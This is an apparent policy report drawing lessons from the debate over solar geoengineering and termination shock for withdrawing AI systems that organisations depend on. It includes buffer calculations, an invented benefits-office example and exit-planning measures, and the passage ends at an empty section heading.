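# Lessons from solar geoengineering governance for deploying AI systems that are hard to withdraw

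## What solar geoengineering is and how far it resembles AI deployment

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), is the deliberate, large-scale reflection of sunlight to cool the Earth. In its most studied form, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release reflective particles into the stratosphere, about 20 km up and above most clouds and weather. Nobody has done this on a scale that could change the climate, but researchers, campaigners and governments have argued for about twenty years over who may test it, who may start it, and whether anyone could safely stop it once the world relied on it.

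Stopping is also a problem for artificial intelligence (AI). A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but by then a hospital or a tax office may have no other way to do the work it used the model for. If the company has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot switch off the downloaded copies. How much AI deployers, regulators and auditors can learn from the geoengineering debate depends on how similar the two technologies are. They are similar in some respects but very different in others, especially when a model has been published.

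### How the cooling works

Clouds, airborne particles, gases and the ground reflect about 30% of incoming sunlight back into space. Stratospheric aerosol injection would reflect roughly another 1% of incoming sunlight, according to *Solar Geoengineering* (Parson and Keith, 2024).

Most designs imitate volcanic eruptions. The aircraft would release sulphur dioxide, a gas that turns over about a month into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which scatter light well. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, it put 10 to 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The cooling of the planet's surface peaked at 0.3 to 0.5°C by mid-1992, according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a policy briefing from Britain's national academy of sciences. The effect faded within a few years because the eruption added sulphur dioxide only once.

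That fading drives most of the argument about stopping. Particles in the lower atmosphere wash out within days or weeks, whereas at 20 km they last a year or two. "Lifetime" has an exact meaning here: the time in which the amount falls to about 37% of its starting value if nobody adds more. An initial mass M₀ with a lifetime of τ years therefore shrinks as

M(t) = M₀ · e^(−t/τ)

If the layer has a lifetime of one year, 37% of it is left after one year, 14% after two and 5% after three. To hold the layer steady, a fleet has to supply M₀/τ every year. At a one-year lifetime, that is the mass of the whole layer every year for as long as anyone wants the cooling.

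Carbon dioxide stays in the air much longer than the layer that would have to offset its warming, which lasts a year or two. According to the Royal Society, about 40% of a pulse of carbon dioxide released today would be gone in 20 years and a further 20% within a century, but 20% would remain after a thousand years.

The particles also don't remove greenhouse gases. Suppose those gases alone would have warmed the planet by 3°C, and a particle layer holds the warming at 2°C. The layer is masking one degree, and most of that degree comes back within a decade or two if the flights stop. Researchers use the term "termination shock" for a rebound that is large, fast and lasting. If emissions continue, the masked amount grows, and the yearly injection has to grow with it.

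Solar geoengineering would also offset the effects of carbon dioxide imperfectly. The oceans would keep acidifying, because carbon dioxide itself causes that. Global rainfall would drop more than if emissions cuts had produced the same cooling. Particles released in only one hemisphere could shift tropical rain belts. Above roughly 10 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, the droplets grow larger, scatter less light and fall sooner, so each extra tonne produces less cooling.

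Whoever started the flights would commit their successors to continuing them, and nobody could know at the start for how long. In the most favourable plan, which modellers call peak-shaving, the particles are needed only during the years of overshoot, until emissions cuts and carbon removal bring temperatures down. The Royal Society expects even that to take from decades to centuries, depending on how fast emissions are cut and how sensitive the climate turns out to be.

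### What it would cost

The Royal Society describes achieving 1°C of cooling with about 1,800 take-offs a day, each carrying 15 tonnes, for a total of nearly 10 million tonnes a year. It estimates the cost at a few tens of billions of dollars a year per degree. This includes developing the aircraft, because no existing large-payload plane can reach the tropical stratosphere.

Smaller programmes would cost less. Smith and Wagner's *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs in the First 15 Years* (2018) estimates an average of about $2.25 billion a year for a gradual start. Smith's *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020) estimates about $18 billion a year per degree of warming avoided. Parson and Keith estimate that preventing further warming after 2030 would cost a few billion dollars a year, rising to about $10 billion in 2050, if emissions follow a moderately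 low path. That would be less than 0.1% of world output.

These figures agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent. Smith's work underlies several of them, and the Royal Society notes that the major assessments draw on some of the same papers. *Re-examining the cost of stratospheric aerosol injection*, an older re-analysis, warned of optimism bias and found that 2 watts per square metre of cooling could cost as much as $100 billion a year. That amount of cooling is slightly smaller than the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide added since pre-industrial times.

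All of these are costs to whoever flies the planes. Bronsther and Xu (2025), in *The social costs of solar radiation management*, tried to price the side effects as well and estimated between $0 and $809 billion a year. The width of that range mostly reflects how little is known about these costs. Still, it shows why calling the technology "cheap" is misleading, because the operator's costs may be small compared with everyone else's.

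### A debate about something nobody has built

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) still describes these methods as "proposed technologies", so the governance record consists of models, small tests and proposals. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, list 29 milestones between 2006 and 2024, most of them reports, principles, resolutions and new organisations. Three are outdoor research projects, and in all three the organisers or local officials called off the outdoor work before it was complete. Another is a company's publicity stunt. Funding has also been scarce. Parson and Keith cite an estimate of $95 million worldwide from 2008 to 2021.

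Nobody has ever had to carry out an exit plan for solar geoengineering, so the field's history provides no evidence that one would work. People can still learn from it how a review committee behaved, or what made a town council halt an experiment.

The people in the debate fall into roughly four camps.

- Research advocates, Parson and Keith among them, want larger research programmes and argue that blocking research raises the risk of an uninformed or hasty deployment later.
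- Supporters of governed research want oversight and public engagement in place before an experiment starts. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, makes this case, and the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), a non-profit that takes no position for or against deployment, works for inclusive governance of both research and use.
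- Supporters of non-use think that the technology should never be deployed, and a 2022 proposal from this camp would also end public research funding, patents and outdoor experiments of any size.
- Commercial developers want to sell it: Stardust Solutions has raised $60 million to develop a proprietary particle for sale to governments, and Make Sunsets releases balloons and, as Chalmin, in *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, reports for an opponents' website, sells "cooling credits" on the strength of them.

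The research and non-use camps disagree largely about how good the governance would have to be. *A Fate Worse Than Warming*, a chapter on catastrophic risk, argues that it would need to be "near perfect for multiple decades" and that a remedy so hard to apply well is a poor one, though it leaves open whether climate change would be worse. Parson and Keith think the bar is lower. They argue that the world would need enough competence and prudence in running the programme, enough acquiescence from other states, and emissions cuts strong enough to end the programme eventually. These conditions are still demanding, but perhaps no more so than those for stabilising the climate without solar geoengineering.

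Neither side can cite a case. Opponents of the research also argue that it tends to lead to deployment. Parson and Keith object that nobody can test this worry if it is used to forbid the research, but they concede that it may have some validity and that it justifies watchfulness.

### Three ways an AI deployment becomes hard to reverse

An AI deployment is hard to reverse if nobody can recall the system or if withdrawing it would do serious harm. This definition covers at least three situations, which call for different precautions. The division into three is this report's own analysis, not a finding from the literature.

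If a company publishes the trained parameters (the "weights") of a model for reading chest X-rays, clinics everywhere can copy and run the model. If the company later discovers a dangerous error, it can issue a warning and a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copies, and some clinics will never hear of the problem.

Now suppose that the company kept the model on its own servers and a hospital sends it every scan. The company can withdraw the model within minutes, but scans then pile up unread until the hospital finds a fallback (another system, another supplier or trained staff). This is dependence, which means that a function can no longer continue acceptably without a particular system. Restoring or replacing the service ends the harm.

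Ten years later, replacing the system may no longer be enough. The hospital has stopped hiring radiologists, the medical school has shortened its course, and the insurer has written its rules for scans read by machine. If every system of this type has the fault, switching suppliers will not help, and training new specialists takes years. The hospital cannot return to its old arrangement because the skills and institutions that supported it have changed.

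Stratospheric aerosol injection has no counterpart to the copied weights, because its particles fall out of the sky within a couple of years without anyone removing them. It is hard to stop because the warming they were holding back would return. In that respect it resembles the hospital's dependence. It resembles the later stage even more if governments let emissions cuts slide while the cooling lasts, because the hidden warming then grows. A hospital's unpractised skills could decline unnoticed in much the same way while the system works well. Both parallels are plausible inferences, but greenhouse warming follows known physics, and a hospital has no comparable way to tell how fast its staff are losing a skill.

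### Comparisons already in print

Few published works compare the two fields, and those that do mostly draw lessons from AI for geoengineering, the reverse of this report's approach. The Carnegie Council (2021), an ethics institute in New York, brought its geoengineering and AI programmes together for a public discussion. Talati treats AI as a warning. She argues that the technology and the profit motive moved faster than any shared oversight, that harms followed, and that a public backlash may yet deprive society of some of the benefits. Geoengineering, in her view, still has a short time in which to do better.

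DSG has gone furthest, beginning a series of essays in March 2026 on what other technologies can teach the field. In *When Governance Lags*, Peterson and Nicholson (2026) introduce the series and choose gene editing, carbon dioxide removal and AI as comparisons. They use AI to illustrate the difficulty of seeking security while exercising restraint, and what happens to governance when several disruptive technologies develop at once. They offer the comparisons as "orientation rather than prediction" and warn that past solutions do not simply transfer. DSG's companion resource, *Governance Analogies from High-Risk Technologies*, adds that some fields mainly show how not to do things.

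None of this shows what an AI deployer should take from geoengineering. That requires reasoning in the other direction, and the nuclear analogy gives the best idea of how such reasoning can go wrong. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Such comparisons matter because, as the American research organisation RAND observes, people already use answers to the question "what is AI like?" to justify governance models.

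Critics of the nuclear analogy raise many objections. Unlike nuclear weapons, which are a narrow class of military technology, AI has uses across the economy. Software is also harder to detect than a physical material like uranium. Private firms lead in AI, whereas states controlled the early bomb programmes. Governments broadly agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, but they have no such agreement about AI, which also changes faster than institutions can respond. Critics also object that nobody can check what a different policy would have done, because history ran only once.

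Hatz replies that most uses of the nuclear analogy do not require a close resemblance. The analogy supplies concepts such as deterrence, widens the range of proposals that people will discuss seriously, and offers cautionary lessons, such as that a policy which worked for uranium would fail for software. In one good example from the review, researchers who propose controls on advanced computer chips borrow from nuclear safeguards the idea of controlling a scarce physical input, and then explain where the comparison fails. Chips emit no radiation for a detector to find, and published model weights have no nuclear equivalent.

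The reply is a good one, but if we can learn from both resemblances and differences, no comparison can fail, and a writer can keep whichever lessons suit. Hatz does accept that transferring a policy directly requires much closer similarity than borrowing a concept. For direct transfer, then, it helps to set the tests for similarity in advance.

### Five questions for carrying a lesson over

Each of these questions is about a feature that geoengineering proposals rely on. If the answer is different for an AI system, any proposal that relies on that feature needs changing or does not apply.

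1. How quickly does harm follow a stop? A slow onset leaves time for repairs, and a fast one means that the fallback has to be ready beforehand.
2. Can anyone undo the act physically? Where nobody can, rules about stopping are useless and only rules about starting count.
3. How many actors can do it? A handful can bargain with each other. Thousands cannot.
4. Who profits from continued use? Those people will resist an exit, and they may also hold the best information about it.
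5. Can outsiders see it happen? Without that, no agreement to refrain or to stop is open to checking.

The answers for stratospheric aerosol injection come from the literature. Some of the AI answers come from Hatz and Talati, and the rest are inferences, marked as such. Two of the entries on numbers and visibility are based on the flight numbers in Smith and Wagner and on SRM360's article *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, which distinguishes symbolic releases from climate-altering ones.

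| Question | Stratospheric aerosol injection | AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly does harm follow a stop? | The layer thins over a year or two. The Royal Society expects more than half of the rebound within the first decade. | Inference: minutes to weeks where a live service has no fallback. Where skills have gone, recovery takes years. Published copies simply keep running. |
| Can anyone undo it physically? | Yes: the particles fall out unaided. The masked warming then returns. | Inference: yes for a system on its owner's servers, no for published weights, and only slowly for lost skills. |
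| How many actors can do it? | For 1°C of cooling, a few powerful states or coalitions, after about two decades of preparation. For a symbolic release, SRM360 counts even rich individuals, at around $30 million. | Many, with private firms in the lead, as Hatz reports. The supply of advanced chips is in few hands, which limits who can train the strongest models. Inference: far more can run published weights. |
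| Who profits from continued use? | Nobody yet. Stardust hopes to. Parson and Keith think fossil-fuel producers might favour it to delay emissions cuts, but have not seen this happen. | Talati sees profit already driving deployment ahead of regulation. Inference: suppliers earn from each month of use, and customers save on staff. |
| Can outsiders see it happen? | A large programme, yes: Smith and Wagner count about 4,000 flights in the first year and 4,000 more each year after. Small releases can escape notice, and regional climate effects take decades to attribute. | Poorly. Hatz finds wide agreement that software is hard to monitor, and some hope for tracking chips. Inference: an organisation's dependence on a system is almost invisible from outside. |

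The second row weakens the analogy most. A proposal for winding down a geoengineering programme may be of no use to the publisher of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can copy and run), because there is no programme to wind down. The arguments over whether to begin at all might still apply.

The comparison holds up better for AI systems that run on their owner's servers, though withdrawal is easier to test with AI. Operators who grounded an aerosol fleet for a week would learn almost nothing, because the aerosol layer would barely thin and ordinary variation in the weather would hide any change. With radiologists standing by, a hospital can switch off its X-ray-reading AI for a morning and learn who can still read a scan without it.

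## Estimating the harm of a sudden withdrawal

In most early climate-modelling studies, a solar geoengineering programme holds back decades of warming while emissions stay very high, then all flights stop abruptly and never resume. The effects of such a stop are easy to see in a simulation. Commentators later cited the results as evidence of one of the technology's greatest dangers, usually without asking how likely such a stop would be. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering: Assessing Risks in the Era of Planetary Security* (2025) lists termination shock as one of three forms of global catastrophic risk from geoengineering.

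Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, objected that risk depends on likelihood as well as damage, and nearly all the research had measured only damage. They worked out what would have to go wrong, and for how long, before a stop did serious harm, and concluded that termination shock was much less likely than people assumed. Several later papers dispute that conclusion. Even if the critics are right about the climate, the method is still useful to anyone estimating what would happen if an AI system disappeared.

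### When a stop becomes a shock

According to Parker and Irvine, a termination shock happens only if the programme was offsetting a lot of warming, stops suddenly, and stays off for many months or longer. So no shock follows if a weak programme stops overnight, or if a strong one winds down over decades or restarts within a few weeks of breaking down.

To decide how much hidden warming counts as "a lot", they needed a dangerous rate of warming, and no accepted one existed. They looked at ordinary climate scenarios instead. On an optimistic emissions path the planet warms by about 0.2°C a decade at its fastest, and on a very high path by about 0.5°C. An earlier proposal had set the limit for extra warming at 0.2°C a decade, and they adopted it. In climate models, roughly half of the eventual response to a sudden change arrives within ten years. The largest cooling C that could vanish without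 breaking the limit is therefore

0.5 × C = 0.2°C, which gives C = 0.4°C

The threshold depends on the limit chosen. A limit of 0.3°C a decade, the figure in *A Fate Worse Than Warming*, raises the threshold to 0.6°C. The returning warmth would also add to whatever warming greenhouse gases were causing at the time, so the total rate could be well above the limit. Parker and Irvine claim no more precision than a few tenths of a degree.

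### Where the buffer comes from

Two delays give the operators time to restart. The particles already in the stratosphere go on reflecting sunlight, and with a lifetime of one year the share left t years after the last flight is e^(−t):

- after a week (t = 1/52), 98%
- after a month (t = 1/12), 92%
- after a little over eight months (t = ln 2 = 0.69), half.

The planet then warms gradually because the land and oceans absorb heat slowly. Even if all the particles vanished at once, about 7% of the eventual warming would appear within a month, a quarter within a year and half within a decade, according to studies that Parker and Irvine cite. They conclude that operators would have several months to resume flights, but they decline to give an exact figure.

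A rough calculation supports them. It combines the two delays, using a smooth curve through the one-month and one-year points, and gives about 2% of the eventual warming after three months and 11% after a year. If stopping a programme would eventually bring back 1°C, that is 0.02°C after three months and 0.11°C after a year. Marine cloud brightening, which would spray sea salt into low clouds, has a shorter buffer because its particles last only days, but substantial warming would still take weeks.

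Farley, MacMartin and colleagues (2024), in *Emulating inconsistencies in stratospheric aerosol injection*, directly simulated interruptions to an existing scenario, including an abrupt end, a ten-year phase-out, and breaks of one and two years. They then used the results to train an emulator, a fast approximation of the full climate model. In the one-year break, the programme lost 20% of its cooling, which soon came back without any rapid rise in temperature, according to SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026). The 20% is probably a share of the cooling achieved so far, which would partly explain why it is higher than 11% of the eventual warming. When the flights stopped permanently, temperatures rebounded over about a decade, at up to several times the rate under climate change alone.

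Averages over a decade don't show how much of the rebound comes early. *Physical Impacts of Deployment Interruption*, by the research non-profit Reflective, uses the same emulator to model a programme that stops in its tenth year, after cooling the planet by 0.5°C. About 0.2°C of that cooling is gone two years later. The programme is only just above Parker and Irvine's threshold of 0.4°C, yet for those two years the planet would warm at a rate equal to 1°C a decade. There is a precedent for temperature changing this fast, since the planet cooled by 0.4°C in the two years after the Pinatubo eruption, but that change was brief and in the other direction. The threshold is good enough for sorting programmes into small and large, but it doesn't show that stopping a small one is harmless.

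If the flights never resumed, wildlife would struggle to keep up with the warming. SRM360 cites a 2018 study by Trisos and colleagues in which species have to move, on average, almost three times as fast after an abrupt end as under moderate warming to stay in a suitable habitat. That estimates the damage once the buffer has run out, but how often it would run out depends on what people do.

### Forced and elective termination

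Parker and Irvine call it forced termination when people want the cooling to continue but can no longer provide it. In elective termination, people could continue the cooling, but somebody decides to stop it.

Sabotage is the usual example of a forced stop. Cooling by more than one watt per square metre would take hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields. Attackers would have to disable most of them and then prevent repairs for months. Parker and Irvine concede that a cyberattack might ground a whole fleet at once. Even then, the operators, or anyone else with spare aircraft, would have the buffer period to recover.

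They also consider whether an economic collapse could end the flights, assuming a high price of about $50 billion for the hardware and $12.5 billion a year to run it. World output would have to fall from nearly $62 trillion to $5 trillion, a drop of more than 90%, before the hardware cost reached 1% of what the largest economies had left. China or the United States alone could lose 70% of its output and still pay for the programme with less than 1% of the remainder. By comparison, European output fell by 13% during the First World War and the Spanish flu, by 8% in the Great Depression and by 21% in the Second World War.

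The sum is correct, but it covers only money. A country that had lost nine-tenths of its economy would probably also be short of pilots and fuel and lack a working government. The number of possible rescuers matters too, and Parker and Irvine accept that fewer states could step in if the technology proves much costlier than expected. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. If that is because few of them could afford a fleet, the expense that makes a reckless start less likely could also reduce the number of states able to step in after a sudden withdrawal.

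Parker and Irvine think elective termination would be even harder to bring about. Opponents of the programme would have to win power at home and prefer a termination shock to every gentler option, including another type of particle or a slow phase-out. They would also have to stop every other capable country from carrying on. Parker and Irvine compare them to people who opposed a nuclear power station near their homes, hardly any of whom would want to close it by causing a meltdown once it was running.

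Discovering a terrible side effect could change this, but only if it seemed worse than the shock of stopping and had gone unnoticed while the programme was small. Parker and Irvine think that unlikely, because testing and a slow increase in cooling would probably reveal effects that severe. They add that if no country can end the cooling alone, a poor country harmed by it would be unable to stop it.

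### What governments would do with the months

The critics mostly accept the physics. They disagree with Parker and Irvine about how governments would use the buffer.

Parker and Irvine assume that capable states would foresee the damage and act in their own interest. They say this requires states only to avoid "wanton irrationality", not to be perfectly rational. They also mention two failures of precaution that count against this assumption, the flooding of New Orleans in Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

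The political theorist Catriona McKinnon considers even this much too hopeful. *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique* (McKinnon, 2020) names the attitude after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that all was for the best. She argues that a state's ability to afford the right action is a poor guide to whether it will act, since governments have failed for decades to make emissions cuts they could easily afford. Spreading the programme across countries does not help if each one makes a different part. If the drones come from China, the nozzles from Russia and the monitoring systems from Canada, an earthquake in one country can stop the whole programme.

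She also expects states and companies to compete for control. Whoever holds a spare fleet has great power and might damage the working fleet to replace it. McKinnon does not claim to know that this would happen. She argues on precautionary grounds that decision-makers are not entitled to assume cooperation when the possible loss is massive, the mechanism is well understood and the loss will fall on other people.

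McKinnon's sabotage argument has a gap. A state that wrecks a rival's fleet to take control must get its own planes flying within months to avoid suffering the shock along with everyone else, and doing so would prevent the shock altogether. Such competition would make interruptions more frequent, but a long one would require something more, such as rivals destroying each other's fleets in turn, which she does think possible.

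Her point about affordability is stronger, though emissions cuts are an imperfect comparison. They cost far more than restarting some aircraft, and each country gets only a small share of the benefit. *A Fate Worse Than Warming* offers a closer parallel in COVID-19 vaccines. Making more doses was urgent and cheap relative to the benefit, as restarting the flights would be, but governments did far too little of it. Three billion extra doses would have cost between $18 billion and $120 billion and brought benefits worth $17.4 trillion.

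The same paper considers disasters that would stop the flights and keep governments busy with other problems. A solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 could cut electricity in many countries for months, possibly years, and so outlast the buffer. Estimates of the chance of a very large solar storm in a decade or so range from 0.46% to 20.3%, so the risk is highly uncertain. A nuclear war could leave spare aircraft damaged or grounded while the survivors concentrated on finding food.

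Baum and colleagues called this a "double catastrophe" in 2013. In their scenario, a war or pandemic ends the programme, and the returning heat then hits people already struggling to survive. After a nuclear war, survivors might first face extreme cold, because smoke would block sunlight while the particles were still in place, and then rapid warming. Baum and colleagues thought the combination could conceivably turn the disaster into human extinction.

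Parker and Irvine respond that a global disaster would also interrupt farming and healthcare, on which everybody already depends. That is true, but relying on aerosol cooling, unlike relying on farming, is still a choice. *A Fate Worse Than Warming* concedes that the danger is limited to the very worst disasters and the heaviest use of particles. The two papers are quite close on that narrower claim.

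In June 2026 four prominent climate scientists, Raymond Pierrehumbert, Julia Slingo, Michael Mann and Valérie Masson-Delmotte, published another warning in the *Guardian*. The headline was an appeal to "trust our expert warnings on geoengineering's planetary risks". Robock (2026), in *'Termination shock'*, circulated the article to a geoengineering mailing list. The four scientists are good authorities on how fast the planet would warm, but their expertise carries less weight on the political question of whether governments would restart the flights in time.

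### How a small yearly risk adds up

A failure that is unlikely in any one year becomes probable if a programme has to run for long enough. If the chance of failure each year is p, the chance of at least one failure in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Over a century, a yearly chance of 1% gives about a 63% chance of at least one failure, 0.5% gives about 39%, and 0.1% gives about 10%.

Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026), in *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics*, built an economic model on this sum. Earlier economic studies had mostly made damage depend on how warm the planet gets. Theirs also counts how fast it warms, on the theory that abrupt change can trigger shifts in ice sheets or ocean currents that would not reverse. The yearly loss, as a share of world output, is

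D = α₁ΔT² + ω · α₂ΔT⁴

ΔT is the warming so far, α₁ and α₂ set the size of the ordinary and the catastrophic losses, and ω is the probability of catastrophe. That probability depends on δ, the current rate of warming divided by a "safe" rate of 0.015°C a year:

ω = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(δ − 8)))

In the model, the chance of catastrophe is one half when the planet warms by 0.12°C a year, eight times the safe rate. Once a burst of warming has raised that chance, it doesn't fall again for the rest of the century. If catastrophe were certain, the loss at 3°C of warming would be 25% of world output.

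Reflective's small programme shows how sensitive the formula is. It loses 0.1°C of cooling a year at first, which alone implies a catastrophe probability of about 6%. Adding ordinary greenhouse warming of 0.02°C a year brings the total to 0.12°C a year and raises the probability to 50%. Nobody knows the true curve well enough to trust such a jump, and Estrada and colleagues call their numbers illustrative.

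The broader pattern is more dependable, since they varied the main assumptions widely. Without emissions cuts, a programme that works throughout lowers the total damage by about 55%. If it stops in 2030, the damage is 15% higher than if nobody had started. If it stops in 2050, the damage is more than four times as high, even though the hidden warming takes 15 years to return. With no emissions cuts and a fast rebound, the programme is worth having only if the yearly chance of failure stays below about 0.5%. Early emissions cuts widen the margin considerably. A programme of only 0.3°C does harm in far fewer of the cases they tried, which fits Parker and Irvine's view of small deployments.

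In the model, a yearly failure rate of about 3% does the most damage. Higher rates do less because a very unreliable programme tends to fail early, while it is hiding little warming, whereas a fairly reliable one lasts long enough to hide a great deal before it fails.

All these failures are permanent, as in *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model in which nobody resumes the flights after a stop and part of the economy's productivity is lost for good. Parker and Irvine, however, argued that somebody would resume the flights. Estrada and colleagues don't estimate how likely a permanent stop is. They argue that climate cooperation would already have failed in a world desperate enough to try geoengineering, and that such a world would probably run the programme badly too. Their argument is a reason to doubt low estimates of the risk, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

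### Applying the conditions to AI

None of these authors applies the three conditions to the withdrawal of an AI system, so the comparison from here on is inference.

The equivalent of strong cooling is heavy dependence on the system, which usage figures measure poorly. An office that drafts nine in ten of its letters with AI may cope well without it, because the staff can still write letters. A hospital may use AI for a tiny part of its work and still be in trouble within an hour of losing it, if that part is checking drug doses and nobody else can do it. A stop is sudden if it comes faster than a fallback can start, and long if it outlasts the buffer.

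The main difference between stopping an aerosol programme and withdrawing an AI system is the buffer, meaning the time before harm begins. An aerosol programme leaves a year's worth of particles in the sky, whereas a live AI service leaves nothing behind. If the service answers emergency calls, the next caller gets no reply, and the buffer may be a few minutes. SRM360 contrasts aerosol cooling with a power grid, whose failure people notice almost at once, and a live AI service is closer to the grid. Some AI work remains useful after the system is withdrawn. A hospital that used AI to plan next month's shifts can still follow the plan, and software written with an AI's help keeps running.

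Parker and Irvine's reassurance about elective termination also fails for many AI systems. They thought no country could end the cooling alone because others would carry on, but a company can shut down a model on its own servers, and a government with authority over the company can order it to. A state that ended aerosol cooling would also suffer the heat along with everyone else, whereas a company that retires an unprofitable model can save money while its customers deal with the consequences. The reassurance does hold for open-weight models, since users can keep running their copies whatever the publisher decides.

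### Two interruptions in 2026

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw them, and they became available again from 1 July. Lawfare gives this account in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

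Customers lost the use of Anthropic's two most advanced models for nineteen days. The models had been out for only three days, so customers cannot have had more notice than that. They could go back to the older models they had used the week before or switch to another supplier.

The stop was sudden, and nineteen days would be far too long for an emergency line to be down. But hardly anyone can have come to depend on the models in three days, so this was a very mild test. The same order would do much more harm if it withdrew a model that thousands of offices had used for five years, particularly if it also covered the substitutes. The episode shows that one government department can do to an AI model what Parker and Irvine thought almost impossible for aerosol cooling. An outage can also last as long as a political decision takes, so customers cannot use a supplier's record of technical reliability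 to estimate the longest interruption they should expect.

Bankruptcy could force a supplier to end a service that it wants to continue but can't pay for. Character.AI, which runs AI companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company promised in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service would keep running.

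If the sale goes through, it will resemble the rescue that Parker and Irvine describe, in which another party takes over after the original operator fails. The auction took about eight weeks, much longer than the buffer of most live services, so this kind of rescue could work only for a service that kept running during the auction. It also needs a willing buyer, which a costly or unpopular service might not find. The rescue would also be incomplete, because the company will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18. Those users could talk to another chatbot, but it would not have the history they shared with this one.

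### An invented example: an office with a backlog

Suppose that an office receives 1,000 benefit claims every day and uses AI to keep up with them. It can tolerate a backlog of 2,100 claims before people start missing rent. If the AI stops, the buffer in days is

B = L / (A − C)

where L is the tolerable backlog, A the number of claims arriving each day and C the number that staff can handle each day without the AI. The last column of the table applies the nineteen days of the June withdrawal to this office.

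| Claims staff can handle per day | Backlog grows per day by | Limit reached after | Backlog after 19 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 700 | 3 days | 13,300 |
| 600 | 400 | about 5 days | 7,600 |
| 800 | 200 | 10.5 days | 3,800 |
| 900 | 100 | 21 days | 1,900 |
| 1,000 | 0 | never | 0 |

Without the AI, an office whose staff can handle 900 claims a day would just get through nineteen days, while one whose staff can handle 300 would be in trouble on the third day. The two offices look the same on an ordinary day while the AI is running. The buffer also shrinks faster than the staff's capacity. A drop from 900 to 800 claims a day reduces capacity by a ninth but cuts the buffer in half.

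A crisis that brings in more work has a similar effect if it coincides with the AI's failure, which is the office's version of a double catastrophe. If a recession raises claims to 1,500 a day and the AI fails in the same month, staff who can handle 900 a day reach the limit in 3.5 days instead of 21.

The average can also hide urgent cases. If fifty of the daily claims come from people with nowhere to sleep that night, the buffer for those claims is only hours. Staff can handle them first only if someone can identify them without the AI.

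To estimate the likelihood, suppose the office expects an outage of more than three days in one year out of five, and one of more than 21 days in one year out of fifty. Over ten years, the chance of at least one harmful stop is 89% with the three-day buffer and 18% with the 21-day buffer.

Estrada and colleagues' result about reliable programmes has a counterpart here. If the AI fails every few months, the manager has a reason to keep staff who can process claims by hand. After eight years without a failure, those staff look like a waste of money. Capacity may then fall from 900 to 300 without anyone deciding to cut it, leaving the office with three days when the first long outage comes.

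## Planning the exit before deployment

The office's three days may be enough to carry out a plan, but not to write one and then hire and train people. Some geoengineering researchers have made a similar point about aerosol cooling and proposed arrangements that operators could make before the first flight. The AI equivalents below are inferences. The US military's removal of one company's models from its systems in 2026 also provides some direct evidence of how long an AI exit takes.

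### Measures proposed for geoengineering

The simplest measure is to stop slowly. Parker and Irvine work out how slowly from the rate of warming that people are willing to accept. If a programme provides C degrees of cooling and the limit is r degrees a decade, the phase-out takes

T = 10 × C / r years

Phasing out solar geoengineering slowly enough to limit the resulting warming to 0.2°C a decade would take 50 years for each degree of cooling. Allowing 0.5°C a decade would shorten this to 20 years, but researchers generally regard warming that fast as dangerous.

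The flights have to continue throughout the phase-out, so the programme can still fail during it. If the programme starts with 1°C of cooling, it needs 30 years to get down to Parker and Irvine's threshold of 0.4°C. If the chance of a permanent failure is 1% a year, the chance of one during those 30 years is 26%. A failure in the last 20 years would be much less dangerous because little hidden warming is left.

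Spare aircraft would let someone restart the flights within the buffer period.

Dividing the programme among several operators also prevents any one government from ending the cooling by pulling out. As a precedent, Parker and Irvine point out that the European Union, China and Russia each built a satellite navigation system even though they could already use the American one.

Spare aircraft and extra operators help keep a service running by making an unwanted stop less likely. They are not exit measures, because they do not provide a way to end the service deliberately. Extra operators could even make a deliberate exit harder, since all of them would have to agree to it.

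Capping cooling below the 0.4°C threshold avoids the need for a long phase-out. Scientists could then study the programme's effects knowing they could switch it off. Even this little cooling might be worth having, because half a degree of extra warming makes a significant difference to coral reefs, heat waves and farming in the tropics. But the cap only protects people while governments respect it, and they will keep facing pressure to raise it if emissions continue.

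Carbon removal is the only one of these measures that makes the cooling unnecessary. Kruger (2015), whom Parker and Irvine cite, argued that nobody should deploy solar geoengineering without an "exit plan" in the form of very large-scale carbon removal, and that the cost of the cooling should include the cost of this removal. As a rough calculation, about 2,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide produce one degree of warming, and removing that much at an assumed $100 a tonne would cost $220 trillion, or $4.4 trillion a year over a 50-year phase-out. By comparison, Smith estimated that the flights alone would cost about $18 billion a year per degree.

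Each measure has a rough equivalent for AI. A phase-out becomes a notice period in which staff take back the work. Spare aircraft become a second system the organisation has already tested and approved. Several operators become several suppliers, provided they don't all use the same underlying model. A cap limits the AI's share of the work to what staff could take over. The equivalent of carbon removal is less obvious, but it is probably paying to train people in work the AI currently does well.

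### Plans that nobody carries out

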